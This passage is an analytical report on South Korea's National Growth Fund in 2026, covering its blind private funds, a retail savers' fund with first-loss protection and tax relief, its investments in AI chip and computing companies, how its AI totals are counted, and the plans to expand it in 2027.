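The National Growth Fund's committee approved each of the investments described so far. For indirect investment, the state chooses fund managers, who then choose the companies. By the end of November 2026, managers had formed 17 funds worth 7.1762 trillion won, nearly twice the target of 3.8 trillion, according to *국민성장펀드 7.2조 블라인드 자금 결성…중소·중견기업 투자 탄력* (전, 2026). That total includes both state money and money from other investors.

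All 17 are "blind" funds, meaning investors commit money before the manager names any company. A manager first wins a commitment from the state, then uses it to attract banks, pension funds and others. Once fundraising closes, the manager buys shares in companies and eventually sells them to repay the investors.

Kang Seongho, the FSC's director for the programme, told The Asia Business Daily (2026) that the FSC would choose managers based less on past profits and more on knowledge of the industry. It would also give credit for having founded a company, even one that failed. Two of the first 11 managers chosen were small firms in a category for managers that had never received policy money. Each of the two was to raise 75 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Indirect Investment GPs Finalized*.

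### What the 17 funds may buy

Nine of the funds can invest across 12 strategic industries. Three focus on AI and semiconductors, and two on companies outside the capital region. The last three finance potential unicorns, mergers and restructuring, and companies that are about to list or have just listed on the Kosdaq, Korea's market for smaller and newer companies.

Every fund must invest at least 60% in small and medium-sized or mid-sized companies. 전 describes this as 60% of the fund's fundraising target, not of the amount it raised. If the contracts use the same definition, the rule covers only about 2.3 trillion of the 7.18 trillion won, or 32%, and managers are free to invest much more of the money elsewhere than the 60% figure suggests.

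The two regional funds belong to a "Regional League", whose 60% quota guarantees regional firms only 120 billion won a year, about 1% of what the whole programme planned for the regions in 2026. In July FSC chairman Lee Eog-weon said that none of the 21 projects approved so far involved a company from Busan, Korea's second city, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Launches "Regional League" to Invest 1 Trillion Won* (2026). Kwak Sungwook, who runs a venture capital firm there, complained that the area had too few self-supporting fund managers. Seoul managers who invest in Busan to meet the quota will still lack local contacts.

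The FSC does not appear to have published how much the 17 funds have invested. Some that closed in October had begun investing by early December, and most expected to start that month. That is four to five months earlier than usual for policy funds, but nearly all of the 7.18 trillion won was probably still uninvested.

### Whose money it is

The FSC also does not appear to have published the state's share. It is probably well below half, because the state normally promises a fixed sum and managers raised 3.4 trillion won more than planned. If the state had promised half of the planned 3.8 trillion won, for example, its 1.9 trillion would now be 26% of the total. If the state's sum is fixed, any first-loss capital in it would also protect a smaller part of each fund.

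Some of the outside money may be public too. 헤럴드경제's *National Sports Promotion Fund, Trade Insurance Fund commit capital in quick succession* reported that Pension Fund National Growth No. 1, part of a pool that invests the reserves of public funds, raised 110 billion won within a week of opening in June.

Private investors had good reasons to join, since the state was sharing the risk and banks needed far less capital for these investments after the FSC cut the risk weight. But managers without a state commitment seem to have suffered. 이데일리's *국민성장펀드 7조 흥행의 그늘…앵커 없는 하우스는 돈줄 말랐다[마켓인]* (2026) reported on 7 December that they struggled to raise anything, while some of the chosen managers filled their funds within hours. If investors simply moved money from one group to the other, the extra 3.4 trillion won adds much less to the country's venture investment than it appears.

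### A fund that lasts 15 years

The FSC expected much less private interest in a fund with a longer life. In July 2026 it presented the Ultra-Long-Term Technology Investment Fund, which is to raise 880 billion won for technologies such as next-generation semiconductors and new drugs. According to the Asia Business Daily, 600 billion won would come from the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund and 80 billion from the government budget. Policy money would supply 680 billion, or 77%, leaving 200 billion for private investors.

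The fund's managers will have seven years to invest in companies and another eight to develop them and sell the shares. Experts at the FSC's public hearing said that quantum computing, aerospace and advanced biotechnology often take at least ten years to earn a return, and that investors often stop funding a technology just before it reaches a critical stage.

Private investors who can wait that long want a large return. An investor seeking 6% a year needs an investment to grow by 34% over five years, but by 140% over 15. The FSC also proposed that the fund not buy redeemable convertible preferred shares, the kind the state holds in Rebellions. Companies would face less pressure to repay, but investors would lose one way of recovering their money if a company never listed.

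Officials set the 77% before any investor had responded, so it is only the FSC's estimate of private demand. The fund was still raising money at the end of November, when the 17 others had already passed their combined target. That fits the FSC's pessimism, though this fund also started later. Whether managers can raise the 200 billion won will be a better test.

Lee was considering penalties for managers who sell too early. The penalties would discourage the short holding periods of earlier policy funds, but they could also lead a manager to refuse a good offer in the fourth year and hold the shares until they were worth less.

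### The fund for small savers

Members of the public can invest through the National Participation Growth Fund, a small part of the National Growth Fund. Savers buy units in one of three public funds, run by Mirae Asset, Samsung Asset Management and KB Asset Management. All three funds pass the money to the same ten sub-funds, whose managers choose the investments, so savers hold the same portfolio whichever fund they buy.

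The plan for each offering was to combine 600 billion won from savers with 120 billion from the government budget. 파이낸셜뉴스's *Even with a 20% Loss, Principal Is Guaranteed* (2026) named DS Asset Management and Mirae Asset as managers of the two largest sub-funds in the first offering, at 120 billion won each. DS and Korea Investment Value Asset Management have the largest sub-funds in the second, according to 도's *'7200억' 2차 국민성장펀드 30일 출시⋯최대 1800만원 소득공제* (2026). Mirae Asset has ties to Rebellions, Upstage and the programme's strategy committee, so savers have particular reason to want to know which companies its sub-fund buys and from whom.

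Each sub-fund must put at least 60% of its money into the 12 strategic industries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Participation Growth Fund Worth 600 Billion Won Launches on May 22*. At least 30% of the total must go to unlisted companies and technology firms on the Kosdaq as new capital, because buying existing shares on an exchange pays the previous owner rather than the company. Managers therefore have to supply only 216 billion of the first 720 billion won directly to companies.

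Savers can't redeem their units for five years. The funds must list on the exchange within 90 days, so savers can sell to another investor before the five years are up, but they may have to accept less than the units' net asset value. Those who sell within three years may also have to repay their tax relief.

The relief lets savers deduct part of their investment from their taxable income:

| Part of the investment | Share deductible | Largest deduction |
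|---|---|---|
| First 30 million won | 40% | 12 million won |
| 30 to 50 million won | 20% | 4 million won |
| 50 to 70 million won | 10% | 2 million won |

Dividends are taxed separately at 9%, or 9.9% with local tax. People who paid the comprehensive tax on large financial incomes at any time from 2023 to 2025 don't qualify for the relief.

A deduction is worth more to people with higher tax rates. Investing 10 million won reduces taxable income by 4 million. That saves 660,000 won for someone who pays 16.5% on their last 4 million of income, but only 264,000 for someone who pays 6.6%.

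### One quick sale and one slow one

Savers bought 87% of the first offering on 22 May, the day it opened, and it sold out within five business days. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Despite the "Open Run" and Sold-Out Success*, the FSC official in charge had asked colleagues not to subscribe so the public could go first.

The FSC had planned one offering a year for five years, but it decided to hold a second in 2026. An official told 헤럴드경제 that the FSC was in a sense releasing the next year's offering early. The second offering opened on 30 September and excluded people who had bought in May. During the first week, the FSC reserved half of it for people earning no more than 50 million won a year, compared with a fifth of the first offering.

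By the time of the second offering, the first fund had given savers little reason for enthusiasm. Jun (2026) reported in *State-backed AI fund draws cooler demand in second offering amid loss concerns* that its units, worth 1,000 won in June, had fallen by as much as 3.9% before recovering to about 1,005 won. The Kosdaq had fallen by about 30% between 22 May and mid-September. 김 (2026) reported in *2차 국민참여성장펀드 첫날 2000억원 판매* that first-day sales were 35.7% of the second offering.

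The second offering closed on 15 October at 519.8 billion won, 86.6% of its target. *이재명 대통령 머쓱...자신있게 추진하던 '이 정책', 국민들 반응은 차갑다* (김, 2026) noted that this included 15 billion won from the three public-fund managers. Savers bought the other 504.8 billion won, or 84% of the target. Lower earners bought about 134 billion won of that (26.5%), less than half of the 300 billion won reserved for them.

Banks sold so little that the fund managers moved 146.9 billion won of their allocation to securities firms. Critics accused the FSC of pressing those firms to sell it. The FSC denied telling them to hurry, and said a high-risk product that savers can't redeem early should be sold calmly. 박 (2026), in *넉 달 만에 뒤바뀐 흥행 성적표···국민성장펀드 2차 고전한 이유*, blamed the weak sales on the low returns and the long commitment. Excluding May's most eager buyers must also have reduced demand, so the difference between the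 two results doesn't reliably show how opinion changed.

### What happens to 10 million won

The government's money takes losses before savers' money does. The FSC described this as protection against losses of up to 20%, which is the state's 120 billion won as a share of the savers' 600 billion. As a share of the combined 720 billion, it is 16.7%. The sub-fund managers add 1–5% of their own money, which also takes losses first. The Asia Business Daily's *National Participation Growth Fund Launches on the 22nd* puts the total cushion at 17.5–20.5% of each sub-fund.

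With a 17.5% cushion, 10 million won from a saver is invested alongside 2.12 million of first-loss capital, for a total of 12.12 million. If the portfolio falls by 30%, 8.48 million is left. The first-loss capital is gone, and the saver receives everything that remains. The table shows what the saver would have, before fees and tax relief, if every sub-fund fell by the same amount:

| Fall in the portfolio | No protection | 17.5% cushion | 20.5% cushion |
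|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.00 million won | 10.00 million won | 10.00 million won |
| 30% | 7.00 million won | 8.48 million won | 8.81 million won |
| 50% | 5.00 million won | 6.06 million won | 6.29 million won |

The saver loses nothing in the first case, about 1.2 to 1.5 million won in the second, and 3.7 to 3.9 million in the third. The 파이낸셜뉴스 headline that savers keep their principal even after a 20% loss was therefore wrong for most levels of the cushion. With a 17.5% cushion, a saver would lose about 300,000 won after a 20% loss.

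Uneven results could also cost savers money, because the first-loss capital in one sub-fund does not cover losses in another. Suppose half of the money is in sub-funds that fall by 40% and half is in sub-funds that rise by 20%, for an average fall of 10%. With a 17.5% cushion, and if all investors share gains equally, a saver who invested 10 million won would end up with 9.64 million.

Fees of about 1.2% a year would take roughly another 600,000 won over five years. For a saver with a tax rate of 16.5%, the tax relief would just about cover these fees. Managers earn a performance bonus if the fund gains more than 30% in five years, or about 5.4% a year compounded.

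### Should savers carry this risk?

The main objection is that the government is asking ordinary people to finance a political programme by buying shares in companies that are hard to value. An unlisted company has no daily market price, so a manager must estimate its value, often from its last funding round. That may partly explain why the first fund fell by only 3.9% while the Kosdaq lost 30%. The fund had also begun investing only in June and probably still held a lot of cash. Either way, its steady price is weak evidence of how savers would do in a long slump.

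The FSC replies that savers know the risks and receive something in return. The Asia Business Daily's *National Participation Growth Fund Sales Begin on May 22* (2026) reported that the FSC puts the product in the highest risk class, that nobody guarantees the principal, and that sellers must check whether it suits each buyer. Jun reported that FSC vice chairman Kwon Dae-young called the product "a meaningful opportunity to share in the growth of future strategic industries". Regulators also argue that a few months is too short a time to judge a five-year investment.

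That is a fair answer to the criticism that the FSC hid the risks, but a less convincing reason to reserve half of a high-risk product for people on modest incomes, who are more likely to need their savings within five years and gain least from the tax relief. Without a quota, though, richer savers might have taken most of the state's protection against losses, which taxpayers with no savings to invest also help pay for. Stronger protection for lower earners would have been a better solution than a larger quota.

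### How much of it goes to AI

So far, very little of this money is certain to go to AI. Of the 17 blind funds, only the three for AI and semiconductors have to concentrate on the field. KDB chose managers for two of them in May and set a target of 200 billion won for each. If the 60% rule applies to their own field, these two must together invest at least 240 billion won in AI and semiconductor companies, slightly less than the National Growth Fund put into Rebellions alone. The third will add to that, and the general funds may also invest in AI companies but are not required to.

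The savers' fund has no minimum for AI either, so a manager could meet its 60% requirement with batteries, biotechnology and defence. It should become possible to check how much goes to AI, because managers must disclose each sub-fund's investments and returns, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Participation Growth Fund to Award Extra Points to Top Managers*. The second offering's sub-funds were due to begin investing only on 19 October, so their first reports may show mostly cash.

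## The cases compared, and the total against the 10 trillion won target

The National Growth Fund's best-known AI investments are stakes in start-ups, but most of the money it has approved for individual companies is in loans to large industrial groups. Amounts in the table are in billions of won, and state money includes KDB and the government budget. The figures for Rebellions and FuriosaAI are final because their funding rounds have closed. The figures for Samsung, Upstage and Hyundai's company are approved amounts, and some of the money may not arrive for years.

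| Recipient | 2026 date | Instrument | State money | Other money | Who bears the first loss | How the state gets out | Relation to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Line 5 | 26 February | Loan | about 2,000 | about 500 | Samsung's shareholders | Repayment | Neither (sells it memory) |
| Rebellions | 26 March | Redeemable convertible preferred shares | 300 | 340 | Ordinary shareholders | Listing, planned for early 2027 | Competes |
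| Upstage | 30 April | Shares | 130 | 430 | Shareholders, including the state | Listing | Neither (uses its GPUs) |
| FuriosaAI | 28 May | Shares | 400 | 420 | Shareholders, including the state | Listing, planned for late 2028 | Competes |
| HMG AI Factory (Hyundai) | 26 November | Shares and loan | 1,216 | 988 | Shareholders, of which the state is 49% | Repayment from rent; no announced plan for the shares | Buys |
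| 17 private funds | By end of November | Fund units | Unpublished | Unpublished (7,176 in all) | The state, where it supplies first-loss capital | Managers sell the holdings | Depends on the managers |
| Savers' fund | May and October | Fund units | 240 planned | 1,120 | Managers and the state | Managers sell the holdings | Depends on the managers |

### Large groups borrow, start-ups sell shares

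The Advanced Strategic Industry Fund alone approved about 3.9 trillion won for the five companies. Samsung and Hyundai account for 82% of that amount, and the two chip designers, the only recipients that compete with Nvidia, account for 16%. Loans make up 76% of the 3.9 trillion won.

Start-ups could not easily have absorbed much more money. The fund can lend Samsung 2 trillion won without owning any of the company. If it had invested 2 trillion won in Rebellions at the price agreed in March, and nobody else had invested, it would have owned about 43% of the company. Rebellions would then have had more than 60 times its annual revenue to spend.

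The approvals of 27 August followed the same pattern. According to *국민성장펀드, 원익로보틱스 1500억 지분투자…피지컬AI 키운다* (도, 2026), the committee approved 1.19 trillion won for seven projects, 83% of it in loans. The largest was a ten-year loan of 560 billion won to Doosan Tesna, which tests chips. That is more than the fund invested in either chip designer, and it covers 65% of the cost of building one factory and enlarging another. A loan to LG Energy Solution covers 80% of the investment in a battery plant. Wonik Robotics, which plans a factory for robot hands, is to sell the fund 150 billion won of convertible preferred shares and must raise another 200 billion won from private investors.

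A loan that covers most of a project is less generous than it looks, because the borrower has to repay all of it. But the borrower doesn't have to persuade private investors, whereas the start-ups had to do so before the fund would commit. The FSC promised more investment than credit, but the fund's decisions on individual companies have so far favoured credit, and the FSC is relying on the private managers to make up the shortfall in investment.

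How early the state would bear losses also varies. In Rebellions, its preferred shares normally rank ahead of the founders' ordinary shares. In the savers' fund, it takes losses before the public does. It would also be repaid after senior lenders in two data centres that the game company Smilegate is building in Goyang, near Seoul. Digital Today reported that the National Growth Fund would put 250 billion won into shares and 250 billion won into subordinated loans. Smilegate will use part of the centres and lease the rest to smaller companies, including other game developers.

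### What the 8 trillion won includes

On 1 December the FSC said that the programme had provided over 8 trillion won in direct investment and other financial support to "AI-related firms" through November, as The Korea Herald reported. March's target covered semiconductors as well as AI, so the two figures are comparable only if the FSC is counting chip companies too. It does not appear to have published a list, but the approvals it announced during the year narrow the possibilities. The next table adds up the main ones, in billions of won:

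| Approvals in 2026 | Whole financing | State money |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers: Rebellions and FuriosaAI | 1,400 | 700 |
| Upstage | 560 | 130 |
| Computing centres: HMG AI Factory, the national centre's capital, Smilegate | 3,104 | 1,832 |
| Wonik Robotics, the switchboard maker Keunwoo, and June's power and chip supply projects | 740 | up to 540 |
| Samsung, Line 5 | 2,500 | about 2,000 |
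| Chip suppliers: Doosan Tesna, Doosan, TKG Solution, Techwing | 1,240 | up to 1,240 |
| Total | 9,544 | up to 6,442 |

Without Samsung, the chip designers and the chip suppliers, the total is 4.4 trillion won. Adding the designers brings it to 5.8 trillion, and adding Samsung brings it to 8.3 trillion. The simplest explanation is that the FSC counted at least the larger semiconductor projects and included private money in each package.

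The count could reach 8 trillion won without Samsung. The FSC announced 4.14 trillion won of approvals on 28 May, but the five projects that Digital Today and Asia Business Daily listed add up to only 1.84 trillion. The remaining 2.3 trillion may be other lenders' money for Smilegate's data centres, which will have a combined capacity of 100 megawatts. If all of it counts as AI, AI projects and chip designers together come to 8.1 trillion won. The count therefore almost certainly includes the chip designers and probably includes Samsung.

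"Provided" almost certainly means "approved". Only 6.4 trillion won of guaranteed bonds is expected in 2026 for all industries, so the fund can hardly have paid out most of 8 trillion won to AI companies. The committee also approved Hyundai's 2.2 trillion won only days before the end of November. Without that package, the table's total falls to 7.3 trillion won.

### Whether the fund met the target

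The total depends on which money is counted. Lee Eog-weon, the FSC chairman, had described the 10 trillion won as state funds linked with private capital, so it is fair to include both. Together, the approvals in the table come to 9.5 trillion won. Two of the private funds for AI and semiconductors aimed to raise another 400 billion won between them, which would bring the total to about 9.9 trillion won, just short of the target.

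The true total may be higher, because W.Media's *South Korea pouring trillions into its AI infrastructure* (2026) mentions support in April for a maker of high-purity hydrogen fluoride, a chemical that chipmakers need, without giving the amount. The fund's total for all industries was 8.4 trillion won by the end of April, but the article describes that whole amount as approved for AI and its supporting infrastructure. The 8.4 trillion won is unrelated to the 8 trillion won figure from December.

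The FSC's figure gives a slightly worse result. If "over 8 trillion" includes semiconductors, it is about 80% of the 10.2 trillion won in the 2026 plan, with a month left. If it excludes chip factories, the fund has exceeded the 6 trillion planned for AI by more than 2 trillion, and the FSC has yet to report separately on the 4.2 trillion for semiconductors.

State money alone comes to at most 6.4 trillion won, less than two-thirds of the plan. Payments are lower still. The only large payments that companies have confirmed went to Rebellions and FuriosaAI, and these included about 700 billion won from the fund and KDB. Samsung and other borrowers may have drawn some of their loans, but only a small part of the 10 trillion won announced in March has demonstrably reached companies.

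### The total for the whole fund

Approvals for all industries rose from 6.6 trillion won in March to 12.5 trillion in May and 17.9 trillion at the end of August. In November, 도 reported a total of 28.3 trillion, or 94.3% of the 30 trillion planned for the year. A few days later, after the FSC finished counting the new private funds, 박 reported a total of over 32 trillion.

That last increase was nearly 4 trillion won, about half of what the 17 private funds had raised. The November total already included some policy-fund money, which probably explains why the increase was not larger. Managers had not yet chosen companies for most of the money. The programme passed its target for the year largely because investors had committed money to funds, rather than because the committee had found more projects.

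The totals also mix two ways of counting. The August total of 1.19 trillion won counted the fund's own 150 billion for Wonik Robotics but not the 200 billion from private investors. The November total of 4.3 trillion included 225 billion from Hyundai affiliates and 763 billion from private lenders. It would have been about 1 trillion won smaller under the August method. The running total is therefore a poor measure of how much risk the state has taken on.

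### A larger programme for 2027

In July, before the fund had finished its first year, the FSC decided to expand the programme from 150 to 200 trillion won. 박 and 김 reported that the programme would supply 40 trillion won a year instead of 30, and raise direct investment from 3 to 5 trillion. It would also support industries beyond the original 12, starting with aerospace. The FSC later named quantum technology as another addition for 2027.

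One year at 30 trillion won and four at 40 trillion make 190 trillion, which is 10 trillion short of the new total. The FSC also plans a company called Korea Strategic Technology Partners, with KDB as a main shareholder. The company would supply up to 10 trillion won over five years from 2027 to technologies that take a decade or more to develop. The full 10 trillion would make up the difference, but the FSC does not appear to have confirmed that the total includes this money.

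The FSC confirmed the yearly 40 trillion won when it presented its 2027 budget on 1 September. According to 이데일리's *국민성장펀드 연 40조로 확대…미래산업에 돈줄 튼다* (2026), the budget would again contribute about 1 trillion won to attract private money. The FSC's whole budget was to double to 9.24 trillion won, but little of the increase could have gone to this fund. The contribution would equal 2.5% of the year's financing, compared with 3.3% in 2026. If it again takes the first losses, private investors would have less protection unless the state provided more with borrowed money.

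The plan for AI in 2027 is "over 10 trillion won", almost the same as in 2026. If both figures include semiconductors, the share of the programme going to AI and semiconductors will fall from about a third to a quarter as the programme grows. If the 2027 figure covers AI alone, it is two-thirds more than the 6 trillion won planned for AI in 2026. The FSC could clarify this by publishing separate amounts for AI and semiconductors, as it did in December 2025.

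### The other strategic fund

The government is also planning a separate 20 trillion won fund that would invest in many of the same industries. It would belong to the Korea Investment Corporation (KIC), a state body set up to invest part of the country's foreign exchange reserves abroad. Lee (2026), in *Korea to launch $13.9 bil. sovereign wealth fund for strategic industries*, reported that the fund would buy and vote shares in Korean companies and help protect those companies from hostile takeovers. KIC's board would approve each investment.

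| | National Growth Fund | Planned KIC fund |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 200 trillion won over five years | 20 trillion won at the start |
| Source of money | Guaranteed bonds, private investors and a little from the budget | Shares the state already owns |
| What it supplies | Loans, infrastructure finance and shares | Shares only |
| End date | The public half was planned to last 20 years | None |
| Position in late 2026 | Approving investments | Needs a change in the law |

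About 16 trillion won of the KIC fund's capital would be shares in state-run financial institutions, including KDB, and 4 trillion would be shares that taxpayers handed over in place of inheritance and gift tax. To get cash to invest in chip companies, the fund would have to sell these shares, borrow against them or wait for dividends. If dividends were 3% a year, the fund would receive 600 billion won annually, less than FuriosaAI raised in 2026. The government may add surplus tax revenue from the semiconductor boom, which would let the fund invest sooner.

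The KIC fund has no bonds to repay, so it could hold shares in a company such as Rebellions for decades, while the National Growth Fund must eventually sell. The KIC fund might even buy those shares from the National Growth Fund. That would let the National Growth Fund sell, but it would only move the risk to another state fund, and outsiders could learn little from the price about what the company was worth.

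The government hoped the National Assembly would change the law by the end of 2026 so that the fund could start in 2027. None of the fund's 20 trillion won belongs in the 2026 AI total or in the 10 trillion won promised for 2027.

### Is the fund growing faster than its rules?

On 30 November, 이데일리's *내년 40조 푸는 국민성장펀드…투자처·수익성 확보 비상* (2026) reported growing calls for the government to put the fund's investment principles in order before expanding it. The newspaper described finding enough investments and earning a return on them as urgent problems.

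Companies and regions had asked for 153 trillion won before the fund made its first investment, almost four times the amount planned for 2027, so demand alone is not the difficulty. But some of those requests may not be for good projects, and the projects approved became much smaller during the year. The first 16 averaged about 780 billion won each. The seven approved in August and the five approved on 17 September averaged less than 190 billion won across all 12. This average uses the September total of about 1.07 trillion won reported in 김 (2026), *국민성장펀드, 해상풍력 등 1조 규모 5개 사업 승인...누적 지원 18.9조*.

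If private managers again handle 7 trillion won, the committee will have to place 33 trillion in 2027. That would take 42 projects of the earlier size or about 175 of the later size. A committee can't examine 175 projects a year with much care, so officials will be under pressure to find more packages as large as Samsung's and Hyundai's, whether or not those companies need the help.

Lawmakers had already criticised the fund's decisions at the FSC's annual parliamentary audit on 8 October. 김 (2026), in *200조로 덩치 키우는 국민성장펀드…심의·쏠림·손실보전 '논란'*, reported accusations that the committee merely confirmed decisions made elsewhere and that the fund favoured particular companies. The committee had approved all 30 investment proposals that reached it, and critics alleged that some members had direct interests in companies seeking funding.

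The committee's perfect approval record suggests that it adds little scrutiny of its own. If it had a one-in-ten chance of rejecting each proposal, it would approve 30 in a row only about 4% of the time. The record does not prove that the committee is careless, because KDB examines applications first and may reject the weak ones.

Lee Eog-weon answered that the fund had review procedures and safeguards against conflicts of interest, and promised that it would manage the money more carefully, 박 reported. In September the FSC had also confirmed that it was creating the two oversight committees it had promised in July. *국민성장펀드 수익률 높인다···운용사 성과보수 최대 20% 확대* (박, 2026) reported in June that the FSC had raised the managers' performance fees to as much as 20% to improve returns on the savers' fund.

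These measures are useful, but they mostly concern how the fund handles an investment, not how much it should invest. The FSC decided on the larger programme in July, before the new committees existed and long before it could know whether any of its start-ups would list successfully. Its answer would be stronger if it published how many applications KDB had rejected and why, and if it treated 40 trillion won as a ceiling. In December 2025 it had promised to exceed the yearly plan if there was enough demand, which gives officials little reason to turn down a doubtful project.

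### What 10 trillion won can buy

Korea's 10 trillion won a year is small by the standards of the largest technology companies. In February 2026 Amazon told investors that it expected to spend about $200 billion that year on capital projects, including warehouses and data centres. Korea's sum was 3.4% of that at March's exchange rate. Samsung planned to spend more than 110 trillion won on chip capacity and research in 2026, more than 11 times Korea's sum.

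The fund therefore can't match American companies in computing power. At the price the science ministry has budgeted for Nvidia's Vera Rubin, 10 trillion won would buy about 26,000 GPUs, a tenth of the number Nvidia has agreed to deploy in Korea. That would leave nothing for electricity or staff. The same sum would pay for only a sixth of Samsung's Line 5.

Chip design is much cheaper. Rebellions and FuriosaAI raised 1.46 trillion won between them in 2026, including private money, and 10 trillion won would cover nearly seven times that amount. Both companies are more likely to run short of customers, experienced compiler engineers or high-bandwidth memory than to fail because the fund is too small. A larger fund would help with those shortages only if some of its money came with orders for their chips.
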